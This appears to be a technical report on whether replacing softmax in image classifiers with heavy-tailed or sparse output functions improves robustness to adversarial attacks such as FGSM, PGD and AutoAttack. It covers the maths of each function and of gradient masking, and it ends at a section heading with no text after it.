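# Does replacing softmax in a classifier's output layer reduce its vulnerability to adversarial attacks?

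## What does a classifier's last layer do, and what is an adversarial attack?

An image classifier assigns an image to one of a fixed list of classes, such as the ten digits or a thousand kinds of object. Most current classifiers are neural networks, and most of these end with softmax, a function that turns the network's raw class scores into probabilities. An adversarial attack makes a small, deliberately chosen change to an image so that the classifier misclassifies it. Such attacks succeed almost every time against ordinary networks, often with a change that people cannot see. Some researchers think softmax is partly responsible because its exponential form drives probabilities towards 0 and 1, and they have proposed replacing it with a function that falls off more slowly.

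### From pixels to a predicted class

Take one image from CIFAR-10, a standard test set of small colour photographs in ten classes. At 32 by 32 pixels, with three colour values each, it enters the network as 3,072 numbers. Each layer applies a function with learned weights to the output of the layer before, and the last hidden layer produces a vector of features $h$, typically a few hundred numbers. A final linear layer then computes one raw score, or logit, for each class $k$:

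$$z_k = w_k \cdot h + b_k$$

The output function converts the logits into class probabilities. Softmax, whose exponential matches an assumption that each class has a Gaussian shape, does it like this for $K$ classes:

$$p_i = \frac{e^{z_i}}{\sum_{j=1}^{K} e^{z_j}}$$

The classifier predicts the class with the largest probability, and that probability is its confidence.

If a classifier gives an image logits of 4, 2 and 1 for three classes, softmax converts them to probabilities of 0.844, 0.114 and 0.042. If the first class is correct, the logit margin (the correct class's logit minus the largest other logit) is 2. Multiplying all the logits by ten for every image doesn't change the order of the classes, so the classifier makes the same decisions, but its confidence on this image rises from 84% to 99.9999998%.

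During training, an algorithm adjusts the weights to lower a loss. The usual choice is cross-entropy, the negative logarithm of the probability that the network gives to the correct class $y$:

$$\mathrm{CE}(x, y) = -\log p_y = -z_y + \log \sum_{j=1}^{K} e^{z_j}$$

The loss for the logits 4, 2 and 1 is 0.17 if the first class is correct and 2.17 if the second is. Training changes the weights in the direction that lowers the loss, while most attacks keep the weights fixed and change the pixels in the direction that raises it.

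### Budgets, margins and what a failed attack proves

Croce and Hein (2020), in *Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness with an Ensemble of Diverse Parameter-free Attacks*, give the usual definition of an adversarial example. Given an image $x$ that the classifier labels correctly, an adversarial example is a second image $x'$ that the classifier assigns to a different class, whose pixel values are valid, and whose distance from $x$ is at most $\varepsilon$, the perturbation budget. The distance can be the largest change to any single pixel value (the $\ell_\infty$ norm) or the Euclidean length of the whole change (the $\ell_2$ norm). The budget is meant to be small enough that the true class stays the same. Carlini, Athalye and colleagues (2019), in *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness*, concede that this is a highly limited model of real attackers, but they argue that a classifier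 that fails against such small changes will almost certainly fail against more realistic threats.

An attack budget has to be read together with the scale used for pixel values. *Adversarial examples in the physical world* (Kurakin, Goodfellow and Bengio, 2016) uses values from 0 to 255, so $\varepsilon = 8$ lets the attacker change each value by up to eight levels. *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* (Athalye, Carlini and Wagner, 2018) uses values from 0 to 1, where the same budget is about 0.031. Many networks also standardise their input by subtracting a mean and dividing by a standard deviation $s$. A budget stated for standardised input must be multiplied by $s$ to convert it back to the pixel scale. With $s = 0.25$, a standardised budget of 0.1 is only 0.025 on the scale from 0 to 1, or about six levels out of 255. The common $\ell_\infty$ budgets are 8/255 on CIFAR-10,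 4/255 on ImageNet (a large collection of photographs in a thousand classes) and 0.3 on MNIST, a set of handwritten digits that consist almost entirely of black or white pixels and stay legible under much larger changes.

Robust accuracy is the share of test images that the classifier still gets right under a given attack and budget. The input margin of an image is the size of the smallest change that alters the predicted class. Against a perfect attacker with budget $\varepsilon$, an image counts toward robust accuracy if the classifier gets it right and its input margin is larger than $\varepsilon$. The logit margin does not determine robust accuracy in this way, because multiplying all logits by ten also multiplies every logit margin by ten without changing any input margin.

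Finding the worst change within the budget is usually intractable for a deep network, so researchers run an attack that searches for a bad change and count the images on which it fails. Some of those images may have adversarial examples that the search missed, so measured robust accuracy is an upper bound on the true figure. In *Adversarial Risk and the Dangers of Evaluating Against Weak Attacks*, Uesato, O'Donoghue and colleagues (2018) call the gap between true and measured risk the model's obscurity to that attack, and they found it enormous in practice. When they used a stronger search at the same budget, the measured robust accuracy of PixelDefend, a published CIFAR-10 defence, fell from 75% to under 10%. A denoising defence for ImageNet fell from 75% to zero.

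### How attacks search

A white-box attacker has full access to the model, including its weights, and can therefore compute its gradients. A black-box attacker sees only the model's outputs, or works on a substitute model.

The fast gradient sign method (FGSM) takes a single step. Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014), in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, compute the gradient of the loss with respect to the pixels and move every pixel by the full budget in the direction that raises the loss:

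$$x' = x + \varepsilon \,\mathrm{sign}(\nabla_x \mathrm{CE}(x, y))$$

They attribute its success to the near-linear behaviour of networks. If a linear score has $n$ inputs with weights of average size $m$, this step shifts the score by $\varepsilon m n$ while changing no pixel by more than $\varepsilon$. Because $n$ runs into the thousands, the shift can be large even when $\varepsilon$ is small. On MNIST with $\varepsilon = 0.25$, a shallow softmax classifier misclassified 99.9% of the altered images, with an average confidence of 79.3%. A deeper network misclassified 89.4%, with an average confidence of 97.6%.

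Kurakin and colleagues turned FGSM into the basic iterative method (BIM) by repeating it in small steps. Each step changes every pixel by one level out of 255, then clips the image back into the allowed range around the original. At $\varepsilon = 8$, their rule gives ten steps. BIM recomputes the gradient at every step, so it can follow a curved loss surface that FGSM would overshoot.

Projected gradient descent (PGD) is BIM with a random starting point inside the budget, and usually with several restarts. Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, ran PGD from 100,000 random starts on each of a few images and found that the final losses clustered tightly, with no outliers. They conjectured that no attack relying on gradients alone would do much better. They also trained networks on images perturbed by PGD, which is the standard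 form of adversarial training. Athalye and colleagues later attacked the Mądry group's CIFAR-10 network and measured 47% robust accuracy, in line with the original claim.

Transfer attacks need no gradients from the target model. In *Practical Black-Box Attacks against Machine Learning*, Papernot, Jha and colleagues (2016) sent synthetic images to a classifier hosted by the company MetaMind and trained a substitute network on the labels it returned. They then used gradient methods to create adversarial images that fooled the substitute, and submitted those images to the MetaMind classifier, which misclassified 84.24% of them. The method works to the extent that the two models have similar decision boundaries, so a failed transfer attack is weak evidence that the target is robust.

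Decision-based attacks use only the predicted class. The Boundary Attack, from *Decision-Based Adversarial Attacks* (Brendel, Rauber and Bethge, 2017), starts with an image that the classifier already gets wrong, such as random noise, and moves along the decision boundary towards the original, keeping only the steps that leave the image misclassified. Its final perturbations were about as small as those of the best gradient attacks, but it needed about 1.2 million forward passes per image on an ImageNet network, while the gradient attack DeepFool needed 7 forward and 37 backward passes. Newer versions such as *ADBA* (2024) use fewer queries by comparing search directions without locating the boundary exactly. These attacks are useful for studying output functions because they don't use probabilities, so an output function that changes only the probabilities and not the predicted class cannot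 stop them.

### AutoAttack

PGD has settings to choose, and a researcher who chooses them badly will overstate the robustness of a defence. Croce and Hein built AutoAttack to take the choice away. It runs four attacks with fixed settings:

- a version of PGD that halves its own step size when progress stalls, maximising cross-entropy;
- the same algorithm with a loss computed on ratios of logit differences, aimed at nine wrong classes in turn;
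- FAB, a white-box attack that looks for the smallest change that flips the prediction;
- Square Attack, a black-box random search that uses the model's scores but no gradients.

An image counts as robust only if all four attacks fail on it. Croce and Hein ran the set on 49 deterministic models from recent defence papers. Robust accuracy was lower than published for all but one model, and more than ten percentage points lower for 13. Using several attacks matters because a single attack can fail badly. On one CIFAR-10 model by Pang and colleagues, the cross-entropy attack left accuracy at 89.48%, while the attack with the logit-ratio loss reduced it to zero.

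AutoAttack became the standard test because it is reliable without tuning, which also makes results comparable across papers. It is slow, and *Practical Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness via Adaptive Auto Attack* (2022) criticises its very large number of iterations. Habibi, Ziu and colleagues (2026), in *Neither Adversarial Training Nor Purification*, still describe it as the common test for deterministic CIFAR classifiers, with scores on the public leaderboard RobustBench, and use a variant of it for their own randomised model. There is some evidence that robustness to AutoAttack carries over to other attacks. Djilani (2024), in *RobustBlack*, tried 13 black-box attacks and found that models optimised to withstand AutoAttack also resisted these better.

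Still, Croce and Hein offer AutoAttack as a minimum, and a new output function is a good reason to test further. Carlini and colleagues point out that researchers tuned existing attacks against existing defences, so there is a good chance that those attacks work poorly on a new one. They also want an adaptive attack, designed with knowledge of the particular defence.

### Gradient masking

Sometimes gradient attacks fail although adversarial examples exist within the budget. This is gradient masking, or gradient obfuscation, and softmax can produce it without anyone intending it. Croce and Hein write out the gradient that a cross-entropy attack follows:

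$$\nabla_x \mathrm{CE}(x,y) = (p_y - 1)\,\nabla_x z_y + \sum_{i \neq y} p_i \,\nabla_x z_i$$

The probabilities determine the weights on the logits' gradients. When the network is almost certain of the correct class, $p_y$ is close to 1 and every other $p_i$ is close to 0, so all the weights approach 0. Finite-precision arithmetic then rounds the gradient to exactly zero. Croce and Hein found a CIFAR-10 model with this problem, on which PGD was almost useless. Dividing the model's logits by a constant made the attack work again without changing any of the model's decisions.

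Defensive distillation, a defence from 2016, got its reputation from the same effect. As Brendel and colleagues recount, it trains the network with logits divided by a temperature $T$ inside softmax and then sets $T$ to 1 for use, which makes the logits effectively $T$ times larger and saturates the probabilities. The success rate of gradient attacks dropped from nearly 100% to 0.5%, then returned to almost 100% once attackers worked on the logits directly. The Boundary Attack, which doesn't use probabilities, needed only slightly larger changes to fool distilled MNIST networks than ordinary ones. On CIFAR-10 the median change was about one and a half times as large, which may be a real gain but is far smaller than the 0.5% success rate had suggested.

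Nor was distillation an isolated case. Athalye and colleagues examined nine defences from a leading 2018 conference and found that seven relied on obfuscated gradients; they broke six of these completely and one in part. Their paper lists the usual signs, to which the last item below adds a check on convergence:

- Black-box attacks beat white-box ones. A white-box attacker can do everything that a black-box attacker can, so this should not happen unless the gradients mislead.
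- One-step attacks beat iterated ones.
- Random sampling within the budget turns up adversarial examples where gradient attacks find none.
- A larger budget brings no more successes, or an unlimited budget still leaves some images standing. With no limit at all, the attacker could simply substitute a picture of something else.
- Accuracy keeps falling as iterations are added, which means that the attack had not finished when the researchers stopped it.

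That last sign can come from masking or from an attack with too few steps, and either way the reported figure is too high. In *Indicators of Attack Failure*, Pintor, Demetrio and colleagues (2022) mention two defences whose inventors tested them with only 7 and 10 steps of PGD. They propose automatic checks for this and five other failures, and warn that passing them all does not rule out a stronger attack.

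Replacing softmax changes the probabilities, and with them the loss and the gradient that most white-box attacks follow. It may also change what the network learns, and so move the decision boundary. Either change could raise robust accuracy. The question is therefore whether, with the architecture and training data fixed, replacing softmax reduces the number of inputs on which some attack within the budget could succeed, or only the number on which a given attack does succeed.

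## What does softmax assume about the classes, and what could replace it?

Bayes' rule gives a formula for class probabilities once we assume how each class is distributed. If every class has a Gaussian distribution with the same covariance, the formula is softmax. If the distributions are heavy-tailed, with density that falls as a power of distance rather than exponentially, the formula gives the classes nearly equal probabilities at points far from all of them.

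### Softmax from Gaussian classes

Let the class-conditional distribution $p(z \mid i)$ describe how the logit vectors $z$ of class $i$ spread out, and suppose that all $K$ classes are equally common. Bayes' rule gives

$$p(i \mid z) = \frac{p(z \mid i)}{\sum_{k=1}^{K} p(z \mid k)}$$

Wang and Loog (2022), in *Enhancing Classifier Conservativeness and Robustness by Polynomiality*, centre a Gaussian with identity covariance on each unit vector $e_i$, which has a 1 in position $i$ and zeros elsewhere. The density depends on the squared distance from $z$ to $e_i$, and this expands to

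$$\lVert z - e_i \rVert^2 = \lVert z \rVert^2 - 2 z_i + 1$$

The density of class $i$ is therefore proportional to

$$e^{-\frac{1}{2}\lVert z - e_i \rVert^2} = e^{-\frac{1}{2}(\lVert z \rVert^2 + 1)} \, e^{z_i}$$

The first factor on the right is the same for every class, so it cancels in Bayes' rule and leaves $e^{z_i} / \sum_k e^{z_k}$, which is softmax.

This equality holds for any vector $z$, so it doesn't show that a trained network's logits cluster around the unit vectors. They usually don't, because cross-entropy with softmax keeps falling as the correct logit grows, which pushes the logits well past $e_i$ during training.

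The derivation also works one layer earlier, on the features $h$. Antonello and Garner (2020), in *A t-distribution based operator for enhancing out of distribution robustness*, give class $i$ a mean $\mu_i$ and give all classes a common covariance $\Sigma$. The term that is quadratic in $h$ cancels, and the log-odds between two classes are linear:

$$\log \frac{p(i \mid h)}{p(j \mid h)} = (\mu_i - \mu_j)^\top \Sigma^{-1} h - \tfrac{1}{2}\left(\mu_i^\top \Sigma^{-1} \mu_i - \mu_j^\top \Sigma^{-1} \mu_j\right)$$

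This is an ordinary final layer with weights $w_i = \Sigma^{-1}\mu_i$ and biases $b_i = -\frac{1}{2}\mu_i^\top \Sigma^{-1}\mu_i$, followed by softmax. The weights determine the biases here, whereas a real network learns the two separately. Antonello and Garner conclude that the Gaussian interpretation is "usually not valid" for modern networks. Unequal class frequencies could account for any mismatch in the biases, but training includes no check that the features are Gaussian.

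Gaussian classes are sufficient for softmax but not necessary, so the fact that real features aren't Gaussian doesn't prove softmax wrong. The case against it has to rest on how it behaves. Its log-odds are linear in $h$, so they grow without limit as a point moves away from the boundary, even in regions with no training data.

### Replacing the Gaussian with a Student-t

In one dimension, a Student-t distribution with centre $\mu$, scale $s$ and $\nu$ degrees of freedom has the density

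$$p(z) \propto \left(1 + \frac{(z-\mu)^2}{\nu s^2}\right)^{-\frac{\nu+1}{2}}$$

Far from the centre it falls like $|z|^{-(\nu+1)}$. With $\nu = 1$ it is the Cauchy distribution, and as $\nu$ grows it approaches a Gaussian. If two classes have the same $s$ and the same $\nu$, their log-odds are

$$\log \frac{p(1 \mid z)}{p(2 \mid z)} = \frac{\nu+1}{2} \, \log \frac{\nu s^2 + (z-\mu_2)^2}{\nu s^2 + (z-\mu_1)^2}$$

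As $z \to \pm\infty$, the numerator and the denominator both grow like $z^2$, so their ratio tends to 1 and the log-odds tend to 0. Because the log-odds are also continuous, they are bounded.

Take two classes with centres at $-1$ and $1$ and unit scale. The probability of the class at $1$ is

$$\text{Gaussian: } \frac{1}{1+e^{-2z}} \qquad\qquad \text{Cauchy: } \frac{1}{2} + \frac{z}{z^2+2}$$

At $z = 1$, the centre of the class, the two formulas give similar confidence, 0.881 for the Gaussian and 0.833 for the Cauchy. The Cauchy's confidence peaks at 0.854, at $z = \sqrt{2}$, and then declines. At $z = 5$ the Gaussian gives 0.99995 and the Cauchy 0.685. The Cauchy also gives 0.685 at $z = 0.4$, close to the boundary, so a moderate confidence can mean either that a point is ambiguous or that it is far from the class centre. Beyond $\sqrt{2}$, the loss of a correctly classified point increases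 with distance from the boundary, so an attacker who follows the gradient from there moves away from the boundary.

Wang and Loog give a similar example with data that are neither Gaussian nor heavy-tailed: one class is uniform between $-2$ and $-1$, and the other between 1 and 2. Far outside these intervals, fitted Gaussians still give one class a probability near 1, while fitted t-distributions give each class about one half. There are no data in that region, so the confidence there depends entirely on which distribution the researcher chose.

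The Gaussian and the Cauchy give the same decision boundary. Each density falls steadily with distance from its centre, so the nearer centre always has the higher density, and the boundary is the midpoint, $z = 0$. This holds in any number of dimensions if the classes share their scale and their degrees of freedom. If the class at $1$ has scale 2 and the class at $-1$ keeps scale 1, the wider class is more probable on both sides of the narrower one. The Gaussian boundaries are then at $-3.57$ and $0.24$, and the Cauchy boundaries at $-6.16$ and $0.16$. Far away, the Cauchy gives the wider class a probability of two thirds instead of one half. Unequal degrees of freedom are worse, because the probability of the class with the heavier tail then approaches 1 far away, which is the overconfidence that the t-distribution was meant to remove. Wang and Loog therefore require the densities of all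 classes to fall with the same power.

### softRmax

For neural networks, Wang and Loog go back to the unit vectors and replace the Gaussian density with the inverse squared distance. This gives their output function, softRmax:

$$p_i = \frac{\lVert z - e_i \rVert^{-2}}{\sum_{k=1}^{K} \lVert z - e_k \rVert^{-2}}$$

softRmax is based on the Cauchy density, which is proportional to $1/(1+x^2)$, but leaves out the 1. At class 1's target, $z = e_1$, the full Cauchy form would give class 1 a probability of 0.75 with two classes and 0.25 with ten, while softRmax gives it 1 (as a limit, since the formula divides by zero there). However, $\lVert z - e_i \rVert^{-2}$ has an infinite integral in any number of dimensions, so it isn't a probability density, and softRmax does not strictly follow from the Bayesian derivation it is modeled on.

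With two classes, the two functions assign these probabilities to the first class:

| Logits | softmax | softRmax |
|---|---|---|
| (1, 0) | 0.731 | 1 |
| (2, 0) | 0.881 | 0.833 |
| (10, 0) | 0.99995 | 0.555 |
| (100, 0) | 1.000 | 0.505 |

For the logits (2, 0), the squared distance is 1 to the first target and 5 to the second, so softRmax gives $1/(1 + \frac{1}{5}) = 0.833$. For the earlier example with logits 4, 2 and 1, softRmax gives 0.404, 0.314 and 0.283, so its confidence in the top class is less than half that of softmax.

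These figures compare the functions on the same logits, but networks trained with different functions may produce different logits. Under softRmax, the cross-entropy loss reaches zero at $z = e_y$, where $y$ is the correct class, so training draws the logits towards a nearby target. A network trained with softRmax would therefore be unlikely to produce logits of (10, 0) for an image like those in its training set.

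As the logits grow, softRmax's probability for each of the $K$ classes approaches $1/K$. Each squared distance expands to $\lVert z \rVert^2 + 1 - 2z_i$, and no single logit is larger in size than $\lVert z \rVert$, so for large $z$ the squared term dominates and the ratio of any two distances tends to 1. With ten classes, one logit at 10 and the others at 0, softmax has a confidence of 0.9996 and softRmax has 0.122, close to the limit of 0.1. Wang and Loog call this return to guessing level "conservativeness". The largest logit always has the smallest distance, so softmax and softRmax predict the same class from the same logits.

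Softmax and softRmax respond to different features of the logits. Softmax depends only on the differences between logits, so adding 10 to both logits in (1, 0) leaves its confidence at 0.731. The same change lowers softRmax's confidence from 1 to 0.502. With two classes, the logit margin therefore determines softmax's confidence but not softRmax's.

Wang and Loog state conservativeness as a property of the input, with the probabilities approaching $1/K$ as $\lVert x \rVert$ grows without limit. This requires the logits to grow as well. But a linear classifier that maps the 3,072 pixel values of a CIFAR-10 image to ten logits has at least 3,062 independent directions in which the image can move any distance without changing the logits or the confidence. Deep networks are not linear, but they also compress thousands of numbers into a few, so an image can be very unlike the training data and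 still have logits close to a target.

### Learned centres: t-softmax and HarMax

Antonello and Garner had derived a similar function two years earlier. Their operator, t-softmax, works on the features and learns a centre $\mu_i$ for each class:

$$p_i \propto \left(1 + \frac{\lVert h - \mu_i \rVert^2}{\nu}\right)^{-\frac{\nu+1}{2}}$$

They replace the last linear layer with a quadratic one, which adds $\lVert h \rVert^2$ to each score and computes the biases from the weights. This requires little extra computation. With $\nu = 1$, the setting that worked best overall in their tests, each class's weight is $1/(1 + \lVert h - \mu_i \rVert^2)$. This is softRmax with the 1 restored to the denominator and with learnable centres. They keep the exponent of the one-dimensional density. A true Student-t distribution over the 100 features entering the last layer of their small network would have the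 exponent $(\nu + 100)/2$, which would make confidence change far more sharply with distance.

HarMax comes from a different line of work. Baek, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Harmonic Loss Trains Interpretable AI Models*, wanted networks whose weights a person can read. They compute the distance $d_i = \lVert h - w_i \rVert$ from the features to a learned vector for each class, and then

$$p_i = \frac{d_i^{-n}}{\sum_{k=1}^{K} d_k^{-n}}$$

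The harmonic loss is the cross-entropy of these probabilities. It reaches zero when $h = w_i$, so the weights of class $i$ settle at a point that serves as the class centre. softRmax is the special case in which $n = 2$, the centres are the fixed unit vectors, and the logits replace the features.

Like softRmax, HarMax tends to $1/K$ as $h$ moves away from fixed centres, but how quickly depends on the exponent $n$. With centres again at $-1$ and $1$, a point at 5 is 6 from one and 4 from the other. The nearer class has a probability of 0.6 with $n = 1$ and 0.692 with $n = 2$. Baek and colleagues recommend an exponent of about the square root of the data's dimension, and suggest using the embedding dimension for language models. For an embedding of 768 numbers, $n$ would be about 28, and the probability at 5 would be 0.99999, higher than under the Gaussian. The probability would fall to 0.685,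 the Cauchy's value at 5, only when the point reached about 72. A function with a power-law tail can therefore still be as overconfident as softmax over the whole range that matters in practice.

A last layer with learned centres has the same kind of decision boundary as a linear layer with biases, because the points equally far from two centres form a flat hyperplane. Baek and colleagues show that the harmonic loss separates five points in a plane, one in the middle of the other four, while cross-entropy without biases does not. Adding a bias for the middle class is enough to separate the points under softmax. Any change in the boundary between images therefore has to come from what the earlier layers learn.

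*Rethinking the Harmonic Loss via Non-Euclidean Distance Layers* (Miller-Golub, Coil and colleagues, 2026) substitutes other distances into the same formula and compares them on accuracy, interpretability and carbon emissions. In its image experiments, the best compromise was the cosine distance, which is 1 minus the cosine of the angle between $h$ and $w_i$. This distance depends only on direction, so the probabilities no longer return to $1/K$ as $h$ gets longer. The length of $h$ also has no effect in Kobayashi's *t-vMF Similarity For Regularizing Intra-Class Feature Distribution*, which uses a Student-t curve to score each angle and then applies ordinary softmax. The curve's heavy tail is meant to keep gradients from vanishing during training, and it doesn't make the output less confident on distant inputs.

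There appears to be no published adversarial attack on a model trained with the harmonic loss. Its formula is similar enough to softRmax that a result for one would tell us something about the other, but the different exponent and the movable centres mean the result might not carry over.

### Tempered softmax, sparsemax and entmax

Instead of measuring distances to centres, Amid, Warmuth and colleagues (2019), in *Robust Bi-Tempered Logistic Loss Based on Bregman Divergences*, alter the exponential inside softmax. They use the tempered exponential, which has a temperature $t$:

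$$\exp_t(x) = \left[1 + (1-t)x\right]_+^{1/(1-t)}$$

Here $[y]_+$ is the larger of $y$ and 0. As $t$ approaches 1, the function becomes the ordinary exponential. Tempered softmax is

$$p_i = \exp_t(z_i - \lambda)$$

where $\lambda$ is whatever number makes the probabilities add up to 1. Softmax can be written in the same way, with $\lambda = \log \sum_k e^{z_k}$. For other temperatures there is generally no closed formula, and a short iterative procedure finds $\lambda$ for each input.

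A temperature above 1 produces a heavy tail. With $t = 2$, the tempered exponential is $1/(1-x)$, so the probability of a losing class falls roughly as the inverse of the distance between its logit and the winning logit, rather than exponentially as in softmax.

Temperatures below 1 have the opposite effect, because the function reaches exactly zero once its argument is negative enough. da Costa and Modenesi (2026), in *Perspectives on Tsallis Statistics for Artificial Intelligence*, review the functions that exploit this cut-off. The general one is $\alpha$-entmax, which chooses the probabilities that solve

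$$\max_{p} \; \sum_j p_j z_j + \frac{1}{\alpha(\alpha-1)} \sum_j \left(p_j - p_j^{\alpha}\right)$$

The first sum rewards putting probability on high logits, and the second rewards spreading it out. As $\alpha$ approaches 1 the solution is softmax. At $\alpha = 2$ it is sparsemax, which is the point closest to $z$ among all valid probability vectors. It subtracts a common threshold from the logits and sets everything below the threshold to zero. Solving the maximisation gives the tempered formula again with $t = 2 - \alpha$, so all of these functions lie on one scale. With two classes, the probability of the first is:

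| Logits | sparsemax ($t=0$) | 1.5-entmax ($t=0.5$) | softmax ($t=1$) | tempered softmax ($t=2$) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (1, 0) | 1 | 0.831 | 0.731 | 0.618 |
| (2, 0) | 1 | 1 | 0.881 | 0.707 |
| (10, 0) | 1 | 1 | 0.99995 | 0.910 |

In da Costa and Modenesi's example with seven logits from 2.5 down to $-1$, softmax gives every class some probability, while 1.5-entmax gives all but three classes exactly zero and sparsemax all but two. Researchers mostly use these functions in language models, both inside the model, to concentrate attention weights on a few words, and at the output, where exact zeros speed up text generation.

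Sparse functions may also hinder gradient attacks. When sparsemax gives one class a probability of exactly 1, small changes to the logits don't change any of the probabilities, so an attack that uses the gradient of the probabilities gets a gradient of zero. This would be gradient masking, which is a separate question from whether training with a sparse function produces larger margins.

As one logit grows, the confidence of tempered softmax slowly tends to 1, and its log-odds have no upper bound. The term "heavy-tailed" therefore describes two different behaviours in this literature. In softRmax, t-softmax and HarMax, the tail is in the distance from a class centre, and confidence eventually falls back to $1/K$ as that distance grows. In tempered softmax, the tail is in the gap between logits, and confidence keeps rising as the gap grows. An argument for robustness that relies on guessing-level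 predictions far from the data applies only to the distance-based functions.

### Wrong labels, unfamiliar images and attacks

Amid and colleagues designed tempered softmax for training sets with wrong labels. They combine it with a loss that uses a tempered logarithm with its own temperature $t_1$ below 1. Cross-entropy has no maximum, so one mislabelled image far on the wrong side of the boundary can have a large effect on the weights. The tempered loss for a single example cannot exceed $1/(1-t_1)$, which is 5 for $t_1 = 0.8$.

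In a two-dimensional example, the two changes deal with different errors. The heavy tail handles wrong labels close to the boundary, since the network no longer has to bend the boundary around each of them, while the bounded loss handles wrong labels far from it. Random errors require both changes. On CIFAR-100, a set of small photographs in a hundred classes, training with 40% of the labels corrupted gave an accuracy on clean test images of 62.55% with the combined loss and 53.17% with the standard one. Without corruption, the accuracies were 75.30% and 74.03%, respectively.

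Robustness to label noise has little in common with robustness to attacks. Wrong labels change the training data, while an attack changes the test image after the weights are fixed. At best, a method that tolerates label noise recovers the boundary that correct labels would have produced, but such a boundary is still vulnerable. Goodfellow and colleagues found that simple gradient attacks fool networks trained on MNIST, where the labels are essentially correct. A bounded loss limits the influence of any one training example, but it does not guarantee any minimum distance between a test image and the boundary.

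The little evidence available agrees with that. *rSDNet* (2026) compares several losses designed for noisy labels with cross-entropy under FGSM, PGD and DeepFool attacks, and none of them has a clear advantage. In theoretical work, *Cross-Entropy Loss Functions* (2023) analyses cross-entropy and two common noise-tolerant losses as members of one family, and introduces a separate family of losses for adversarial robustness.

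Antonello and Garner were addressing unfamiliar images, a problem closer to this report's question because an overconfident output function is at fault in both cases. In their toy example with three classes, softmax assigns a remote point to one class with probability 1, while t-softmax gives 0.5, 0.25 and 0.25. The gains on real images were mixed. But an adversarial image is by definition very close to a normal one, and its logits need not fall in the remote region where a heavy-tailed function is less confident. If an attack moves the logits from (1, 0) to (0, 1), softRmax predicts the wrong class with a confidence of 1, compared with 0.731 for softmax.

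Of these groups, only Wang and Loog proposed their function as a defence. They attribute its better accuracy under FGSM and BIM partly to its tail, which draws gradient attacks outward, and partly to how the function affects training. Large weights would push the logits past their targets, so the network cannot keep lowering its loss by making the transition between classes steeper. Wang and Loog argue that the network instead moves the boundary away from the data.

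## Does swapping the output function after training change which inputs fool the classifier?

Swapping the output function after training doesn't change which inputs fool the classifier, as long as the new function still gives the highest probability to the class with the largest logit, as softRmax does. With the weights fixed, the swap changes only the confidence and the gradient that an attacker gets from the loss. This can make an attack fail, but every input that fooled the classifier before still fools it.

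### Same decisions, same input margins

Let $z(x)$ be the logits that a trained network computes for an image $x$. Since $\lVert z - e_i \rVert^2 = \lVert z \rVert^2 - 2z_i + 1$, softRmax can be written as

$$p_i = \frac{\left(\lVert z \rVert^2 + 1 - 2z_i\right)^{-1}}{\sum_{k=1}^{K} \left(\lVert z \rVert^2 + 1 - 2z_k\right)^{-1}}$$

The sum and the term $\lVert z \rVert^2 + 1$ are the same for every class. If $z_i > z_j$, class $i$ has the smaller squared distance, and because squared distances are never negative, it has the larger probability. Softmax also ranks the classes by their logits, because the exponential is an increasing function. Both functions therefore predict the class

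$$C(x) = \arg\max_i \, z_i(x)$$

In symbols, the input margin of $x$ is

$$\min \left\{ \lVert x' - x \rVert : C(x') \neq C(x) \right\}$$

Which inputs fool the classifier depends on the network only through $C$, the function that assigns each image its predicted class. If two output functions lead to the same $C$, every image has the same input margin and the same adversarial examples within any perturbation budget, so the true robust accuracy is also the same.

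The argument also applies to sparsemax, entmax and tempered softmax, which divides all the logits by a positive constant. Sparsemax can give several classes zero probability, but the class with the largest logit still gets the largest probability.

Swapping in t-softmax or HarMax after training can change which inputs fool the classifier, because both replace the last linear layer too. They rank the classes by the distance from the features $h$ to a centre $w_i$, which is equivalent to ranking them by $w_i \cdot h - \frac{1}{2}\lVert w_i \rVert^2$. A linear layer ranks them by $w_i \cdot h + b_i$. Putting HarMax on weights trained with softmax is therefore guaranteed to preserve the decisions only if every bias $b_i$ equals $-\frac{1}{2}\lVert w_i \rVert^2$, up to a constant shared by all classes. Otherwise the decision boundary would move, though not necessarily away from the data.

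For softRmax, then, any real gain in robustness has to come from training with it.

### A gradient that leads away from the boundary

Take two classes, with the correct one first, and write $d_1$ and $d_2$ for the squared distances from the logits to the two targets. The softRmax loss is

$$-\log p_1 = \log\left(1 + \frac{d_1}{d_2}\right)$$

so an attacker raises the loss by raising $d_1/d_2$. At the logits (2, 0), the distances are $d_1 = 1$ and $d_2 = 5$, with gradients $(2, 0)$ and $(4, -2)$. The quotient rule gives

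$$\nabla_z \frac{d_1}{d_2} = \frac{5\,(2, 0) - 1\,(4, -2)}{25} = \frac{(6, 2)}{25}$$

The loss rises fastest along (6, 2), which increases the correct logit three times as fast as the wrong one. A step to (2.6, 0.2) uses part of the attacker's budget and raises the loss from 0.18 to 0.30, but it also raises the logit margin from 2 to 2.4, leaving the attacker farther from a misclassification.

At (0.8, 0.1), the same calculation gives a direction proportional to $(-0.66, 0.38)$. A step in this direction lowers the correct logit and raises the wrong one, so the margin shrinks, as the attacker intended.

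A general condition separates these cases. With $m = z_1 - z_2$ and $s = z_1 + z_2$, differentiating $d_1/d_2$ with respect to $m$ shows that the attack increases the margin exactly when

$$m^2 > 1 + (s - 1)^2$$

For logits of the form $(a, 0)$ this reduces to $a > 1$. Raising the softRmax loss therefore pushes logits farther out if they are already past their target, and towards the boundary if they fall short of it. Cross-entropy with softmax tends to drive the logits well past the unit vectors, so if softRmax replaced softmax after training, the attack would probably push the logits of most images farther out instead of towards the boundary. Measured robust accuracy could then rise a great deal while true robust accuracy remained unchanged.

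The diversion doesn't happen under softmax. The cross-entropy gradient given earlier implies that a step changes the gap between the correct logit and any other logit $z_i$ in proportion to $p_y - 1 - p_i$, which is always negative. At (2, 0) the gradient with respect to the logits is $(-0.119, 0.119)$.

These directions are in logit space, but an attacker can change only the pixels. With two classes, the softmax loss depends only on the margin, so a small enough gradient step on the pixels lowers the margin in any network. The softRmax loss also depends on the sum of the logits, and the earlier layers affect the path the logits take. A gradient step moves the logits along (6, 2) if their pixel gradients are equal in length and perpendicular. In a real network the direction will differ somewhat, and FGSM and BIM change it further by keeping only the sign of each component of the pixel gradient.

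With two classes, the softRmax loss is still below $\log 2$ wherever the classifier is right and above $\log 2$ wherever it is wrong, so an exhaustive search for the highest loss within the budget would find an adversarial example if one existed. But a gradient attack uses only the local slope, which leads outward beyond the target.

### Is this gradient obfuscation?

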